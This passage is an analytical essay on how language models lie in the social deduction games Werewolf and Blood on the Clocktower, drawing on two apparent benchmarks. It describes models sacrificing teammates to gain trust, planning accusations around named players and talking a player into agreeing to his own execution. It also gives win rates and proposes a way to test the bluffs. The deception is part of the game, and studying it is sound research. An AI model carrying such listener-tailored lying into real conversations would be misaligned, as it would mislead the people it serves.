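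Sacrificing a teammate is a well-known tactic, and several models used it in much the same way. The Decoder cites it as an example of spontaneous creativity, and the designers may not have programmed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash voted against a doomed partner because one vote could not save him. Qwen3 led the accusations against its partner after he accidentally revealed whom they had attacked. The reasoning that Foaster prints for Kimi-K2 and Flash is about how the village as a whole will see the survivor, and doesn't mention any villager who might be especially impressed.

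Villagers who know that a werewolf may sacrifice a partner to gain trust can allow for it. Grok-4, playing the witch, noticed that Oscar had gained trust by voting against Eve, a werewolf. It concluded that the two had probably been partners, so it poisoned Oscar, which won the game. A werewolf that kept track of how its listeners think would check whether any of them reasoned like this before giving up a partner.

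### Planning the next day around named players

The night chats contain better evidence of attention to individuals. In one, GPT-5 plays both werewolves, Grace and Nina. Grace has just become mayor, and Mona is the only player who did not vote for her. The werewolves decide against killing Mona because her death would point to Grace. They choose Oscar, a rival candidate, so that suspicion will fall on Bob and Jules. They plan for Nina to then cast doubt on Bob to set him against Jules, and to defend Mona to look innocent.

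The next day Bob does turn to Jules, but he only asks for details, and he also calls Mona suspicious. His quoted remark is milder than Foaster suggests in saying that events followed the script exactly. The prediction was also not difficult, since a villager under pressure will often point at somebody else. But the werewolves did choose their kill and plan their accusations according to how particular players had voted. If Bob had been the one who refused to support Grace, the plan would presumably have changed.

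In another printed chat, the werewolves Frank and Charlie go beyond the public record to work out who the seer might be. Charlie is the mayor, and Nina has claimed to be the witch. The werewolves leave Nina alone because a real witch could save herself and poison one of them, and because the village might later vote her out. Frank adds that if the seer checked either Charlie or Nina, it probably chose Charlie for being mayor. Frank therefore thinks anyone who attacks Charlie with unusual confidence is probably the seer, and that the werewolves should get rid of that player next.

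This plan uses a villager's future behaviour as a sign of what that villager secretly knows. Of the episodes Foaster prints, it comes closest to listener tracking, but it is more about whom to kill or vote out than what to say. Foaster does not name the model.

GPT-5's public speeches vary less. In three printed games where it is a werewolf, it campaigns for mayor or runs the discussion by demanding structure, reasons for every vote and consistent answers. In one of them it uses the demand for consistency against the seer, Liam, who had promised to be decisive but was now being cautious to hide his role. Foaster reports that GPT-5 has a similar style when it plays on the village's side, which may be why the other players find it hard to tell when it is lying.

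Foaster's commentary also needs checking against the speeches it quotes. It praises GPT-5-mini, playing a lone werewolf called Alice, for endorsing a villager's false memory of an earlier vote. In the quoted speech, Alice corrects the memory and uses the mistake as a reason to vote against the villager.

### A related game with more ways to lie

Newer models appear in Clocktower Bench, which Patel published in November 2026 after spending about $20,000 on it. Blood on the Clocktower resembles Werewolf in outline. An evil team whose members know one another hides among a larger good team, its leader, the Demon, kills at night, and the players vote to execute somebody by day. Good wins by executing the Demon. Several other rules change what a liar can do:

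- As Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains, every player has a unique role with special abilities, and dead players go on talking.
- Players can talk in private.
- An honest player's information may be false, because some roles interfere with others.

In the basic version of Werewolf, if Farid and Carla report contradictory checks, one of them must be lying. In Clocktower the contradiction may have an innocent explanation, so a false story can survive evidence that would expose it in Werewolf. Clocktower players can also talk privately, which lets a liar tell each listener a different story and hope they never compare what they heard. In Werewolf, Farid has to tell Edith and Dev the same story, and it has to suit them both. Success in Clocktower is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would lie in Werewolf.

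Patel ran 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which corresponds to winning 92% of games on the usual Elo scale. This is strong evidence of progress at the game as a whole, but the rating combines good-side and evil-side games, so Astra could have gained much of its lead by finding Demons rather than hiding them.

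Splitting results by side matters because an overall rating can hide differences between models. On a separate leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same rating, 1747 and 1743, each with a margin of error of about 100. Kimi won 76% of its games on the good side and 74% on the evil side, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. Kimi played 34 matches and MiMo 26, so chance could explain the gap between them on the evil side.

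### Two planned bluffs

Patel describes two bluffs in detail. In the first, Astra plays the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claims to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. Harper's teammate Alex is the Baron, whose power does not depend on staying alive. Alex privately suggests that Harper accuse him, since an Undertaker, who learns the true role of an executed player, could then confirm the accusation. The village executes Alex, and the Undertaker announces that he was the Baron. Everyone then trusts Harper, and the evil team wins.

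This is a partner sacrifice, but more elaborate than the ones in Foaster's games. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up partners who were already lost, while Alex volunteered. The plan also relied on a good player later learning something and reporting it honestly. But Alex planned around a role without knowing whether anyone held it, so he did not fit the bluff to what a particular player knew or suspected.

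The Werewolf equivalent would be for Farid to claim to be the seer and accuse Ben, in a version that reveals roles. Suppose the villagers think that Farid is equally likely to be a real or a false seer. A real seer's accusation is always right, and a false seer accuses a real partner with probability q. Once Ben's role is public, the villagers should believe Farid with probability

1 / (1 + q).

This is 91% if q is 0.1 and 67% if q is 0.5. Like the false seer claim, the sacrifice works best when few players use it. Losing Ben also hurts more in Werewolf, where he is half of the team. Farid would gain much less from the sacrifice under the seven-player rules, which never reveal Ben's role.

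In the second game, Claude Opus 5.5 plays the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. A good player, also called Harper, is the Saint, and the evil team wins at once if the village executes him. Harper has told everybody that he is the Saint to protect himself. The village has correctly identified the Demon, Jules, but one of Jules's teammates can become the new Demon when he dies. She notes in private that the villagers would have no way of knowing.

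She therefore joins the attack on Jules, but says that if the game continues after his execution, the village should execute Harper the next day. She argues that Harper will have misled them about Jules and is probably lying about being the Saint too. Harper believes that Jules is the Demon and that the game will end, so he calls it a fair deal. Jules supports the plan in his last words.

Joining the vote against a lost partner is a familiar tactic, but the condition is different because it works only on listeners who think the Demon's death must end the game. It also uses Harper's confidence to get him to agree to his own execution. Of the episodes Foaster and Patel print, this is the clearest case of a lie built around what a specific player has claimed and believes.

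Patel selected both games for their impressive play and does not report how often models attempt such bluffs or how often they fail. He also says the games show the limits of current models in planning and reasoning over a long game. The good players' mistakes helped both plans. The Undertaker took a correct accusation as proof of honesty, and Harper never asked whether the Demon might have a successor.

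An experimenter could test the second bluff by rewinding the game to just before the teammate spoke and having another player warn everybody that a new Demon might take over. If the game then continued, that would be much weaker evidence against Harper. If the teammate still proposed the deal in the same words, she would be repeating a trick and ignoring what her listeners now knew.
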